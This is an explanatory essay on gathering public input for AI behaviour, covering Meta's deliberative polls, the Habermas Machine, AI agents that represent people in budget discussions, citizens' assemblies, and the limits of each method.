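Meta cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know. An ordinary poll would have found nearly the same thing. In Brazil, support was 78% both before and after the discussions, and in Germany it went from 77% to 74%. Spain was the only country where the average rating rose significantly more than in the control group. The discussions did strengthen opposition to using conversations in secret.

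Outsiders also can't tell what Meta would have done without the poll. When Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced the 2024 results, it said Meta would disclose more about how it used them. Meta's page on that poll, updated in March 2026, lists findings but names no product change. The most specific example is a speech-detection tool called mute assist. Meta says an earlier forum on bullying in virtual worlds played a direct role in adding it. None of these examples involves training a model on what participants said.

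### The Habermas Machine

A deliberative poll produces ratings, but a developer writing a constitution or a Model Spec needs sentences. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, drafts them. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that in deliberation the better argument should prevail over bargaining power.

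Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question. A language model turns the opinions into several draft statements for the whole group. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one. The members then criticize the winning draft, and the system writes revised drafts and selects one in the same way.

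The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to human mediators' statements about 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, roughly as much as if four people in 100 switched sides on an evenly split question. The team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

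A 56% win rate is a small advantage, so the stronger argument for the machine is that it can serve many groups at once. But it doesn't brief people or check facts, so it can't repair uninformed opinions as a deliberative poll is meant to. It also chooses drafts from rankings, which leave out strength of preference. In the charity example, 60% of users would give first place to a statement favoring diagrams, even though the screen-reader users have far more at stake. Those users can explain this in their critiques. The researchers analyzed the texts and found that successful statements did incorporate dissenting views, but the voting rule doesn't require this.

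People may also endorse a statement because it is vague. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* when they had AI agents write rules for swarms of other AI agents. The agents agreed so readily that all 1,000 simulated discussions ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers then switched to a task of dividing a fixed budget among four priorities, where more money for one means less for the others. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for using personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

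### Agents that deliberate for people

In Anthis and colleagues' system, an AI agent interviews a person and then speaks for them in a discussion with other agents. After each round of messages, another AI system redrafts the policy. This could give people a say in many more decisions, including technical ones they would need training to follow and ones that depend on information a company can't publish.

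It matters a lot whether everyone's agent has the same influence. The researchers tested this in 5,947 discussions between agents that represented simulated people. They measured influence by the overlap between a person's preferred budget and the final one. If someone wants to split the money 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among four priorities, and the group gives each 25%, the two budgets differ on where 20% of the money goes, so the overlap is 80 points.

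Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Speaking later in the discussion and stating preferences in numbers also helped. Honest numbers helped more than exaggerated ones, which is encouraging because exaggeration can distort other kinds of scores. Instructions to argue with logic instead of personal stories made no significant difference. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the other four, and agents based on Mistral Large had less.

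Next, 746 Americans each tried three processes in random order: joining a discussion themselves, being represented by an agent, and being interviewed by a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average satisfaction was 7.6 with joining the discussion, 6.9 with the agent and 6.1 with the single AI system. Most preferred to take part themselves.

Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI system and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process, where the single system scored 0.26 standard deviations below agents and 0.38 below direct discussion. The same calculation gives lower figures for the other two measures of satisfaction: about 58% when people compared the three processes side by side, and 40%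 in ratings made during the discussions. For fairness, the remaining difference between agents and taking part directly was not statistically significant.

In "direct discussion", one person talked with four AI agents, and some participants found it hard to keep up. The study therefore doesn't compare agents with a meeting of people. Participants were evenly split when the researchers asked them to imagine that comparison.

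Satisfaction also doesn't show that the budget was better. A deliberative poll is supposed to change minds, and a person whose agent does the talking has less chance to reconsider. Participants revised their own budgets after both processes, by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part themselves and 13.9 when an agent took part for them. Some of the change in both cases may be ordinary inconsistency, because no comparison group filled in the budget twice without either process in between.

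People generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt theirs had been "steamrolled". People with less cooperative agents were more satisfied with how they were represented. This gives everyone a reason to ask for a stubborn agent, and 80% of participants were at least moderately worried that people would manipulate the system. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting each agent's number of turns but have not yet tested this.

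### From recommendations to a training objective

Citizens' assemblies go further than polls by asking a small group of randomly selected people to write recommendations together. Snohomish County in Washington State held one in 2026 on how the local government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 residents met over three weekends and considered subjects including bias, accuracy and the environmental footprint of data centers. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations "with strong consensus".

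Forty people are too few to measure public opinion precisely. If half of an assembly this size supports a proposal, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, compared with five for the 393 Americans in the 2023 poll. An assembly is more useful for its reasoning and for proposals the organizers hadn't thought of.

Its recommendations are also addressed to a government, and a county can act on them by changing its purchasing rules or training its staff. A developer would have more work to do. Suppose an assembly recommends that a county chatbot admit when it is unsure. Somebody has to decide how unsure the chatbot must be before it says so, and what to do when a warning would make an urgent answer harder to follow. They then have to write prompts that test the rule, and either judge the chatbot's answers or instruct an AI grader to judge them. If the developer uses the method from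 the public constitution project, the residents' three weekends of discussion will reach the model as the grader's binary votes. A recommendation about data centers couldn't become part of a chatbot's reward.

Discussion doesn't remove the problem of combining opinions either. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) argue for using public deliberation to guide powerful AI systems. They concede that turning many considered judgments into one decision requires an aggregation rule, and they don't take a firm position on which rule is right.

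### Who turns up

Most people asked to spend a weekend discussing chatbots do not take part. Of the 16,344 people YouGov interviewed in 2023, about a third were interested. The organizers invited 3,974 of these, and 39% of them took part. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* also reports high dropout, with 271 of the 570 people in the treatment and control groups completing the final survey.

The organizers weighted the 2023 results to match each population on traits such as age, gender and education. Chang and colleagues go too far in concluding that the results apply to the general public. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. The Pew Research Center found that 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023, and 23% by the following February. The questions differ slightly, but a gap this large suggests that the poll attracted people already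 interested in AI.

The control group partly addresses this problem, because its members had also said they were interested. But 74% of them finished, about twice the rate for people invited to the discussions, so those who spent a weekend in the discussions may have been more open to changing their minds. Meta says it offers help with childcare, equipment and internet access, which should help some people take part, though not those who find the subject dull.

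### Framing by the organizers

Meta chose the countries for the 2023 poll and helped run it. Afterward, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact was 4 to 9 percentage points higher in every country. MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* suggested that AI companies could benefit from advertising campaigns that teach consumers about the technology, and a critic could argue that the poll had been such a campaign.

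Defenders can point to outside advisers, competing experts, and results that a company might not welcome. Participants turned against the secret use of their conversations. In Spain and the United States, the share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. Many people tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys, so their own experience may explain some of the warmer views.

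The wording of the proposals is harder to defend. In several, participants had to decide whether chatbots should use people's data "to offer the best user experience", which includes a benefit but no disadvantage. The briefings did list disadvantages, but participants saw the question last. Wording matters most when people form their preferences during the event rather than beforehand. Organizers could measure its effect by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the briefing and the questions.

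### Dominant speakers and polarization

Critics of deliberation, including the political theorists Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young, have long argued that discussion favors people with more status and confidence. The Stanford platform tries to prevent this by controlling the speaking queue and prompting quiet members. Anthis and colleagues went further by giving their agents aliases and limiting them to one text message per round, yet the wordier and less cooperative agents still had more influence. Giving everyone the same number of turns therefore doesn't guarantee equal influence. A deliberative poll has some further protection because it counts each person's final ratings separately, so a forceful speaker has to persuade the others and can't just wear them down until they sign a statement.

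Discussion can also push people apart. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that like-minded groups tend to become more extreme as they talk. Fishkin replies that deliberative polls mix people with different views and give them balanced material. In 2019, he and his colleagues tested this with America in One Room, a deliberative poll of more than 500 registered US voters, and found large changes that brought Republicans and Democrats closer together.

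The evidence on AI is mostly similar. In 2023, people who had and hadn't used chatbots started with somewhat different views, and the gaps generally narrowed after they studied and discussed the issues. But some questions stayed divisive. In Germany, support for letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose from 26% to 37%, while opposition stayed at about 50%. Fewer people were undecided or in the middle afterward, so opinion was more visibly split, even though the average rating had moved toward the center of the scale.

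### Whether the effort lasts and pays

If people return to their old opinions within a month, a company may be designing products for views they no longer hold. Fishkin and his colleagues surveyed the America in One Room participants again about a year later and found that they had voted differently from the control group. The researchers attribute the difference to greater political engagement, so it doesn't show that particular opinions last, especially opinions about a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

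Defenders can also reply that a conclusion doesn't become worse when people forget the arguments for it, just as a verdict stands after the jurors have forgotten the evidence. That reply is more convincing for a question such as whether companies may use conversations in secret than for everyday design, because most users will never attend the briefing. Before the 2023 discussions, 34% of American participants wanted chatbots to say in every reply that they are bots, and afterward only 19% did. A developer who follows the second figure will disappoint some users who still want that reminder.

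The Snohomish residents spent more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each. At one minute per vote, the same time would produce 60,000 votes, more than the public constitution project collected. Organizers also have to pay for experts, briefings and recruitment. Meta says it addressed this by choosing questions about basic values in 2023, so that it could apply the results to many product decisions over several years. Software that moderates the discussions also removes the need for a trained moderator in every group.

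The expense is easiest to justify where studying the issue changes people's answers, and in the 2023 poll it detectably did so in about one comparison in five. Chang and colleagues argue that the unchanged opinions are valuable too, because people kept them after hearing the arguments against them. But until a developer pays for the discussions, it can't know which opinions people will keep. Running a small deliberative poll alongside a large ordinary survey would at least show which survey answers to treat with caution.
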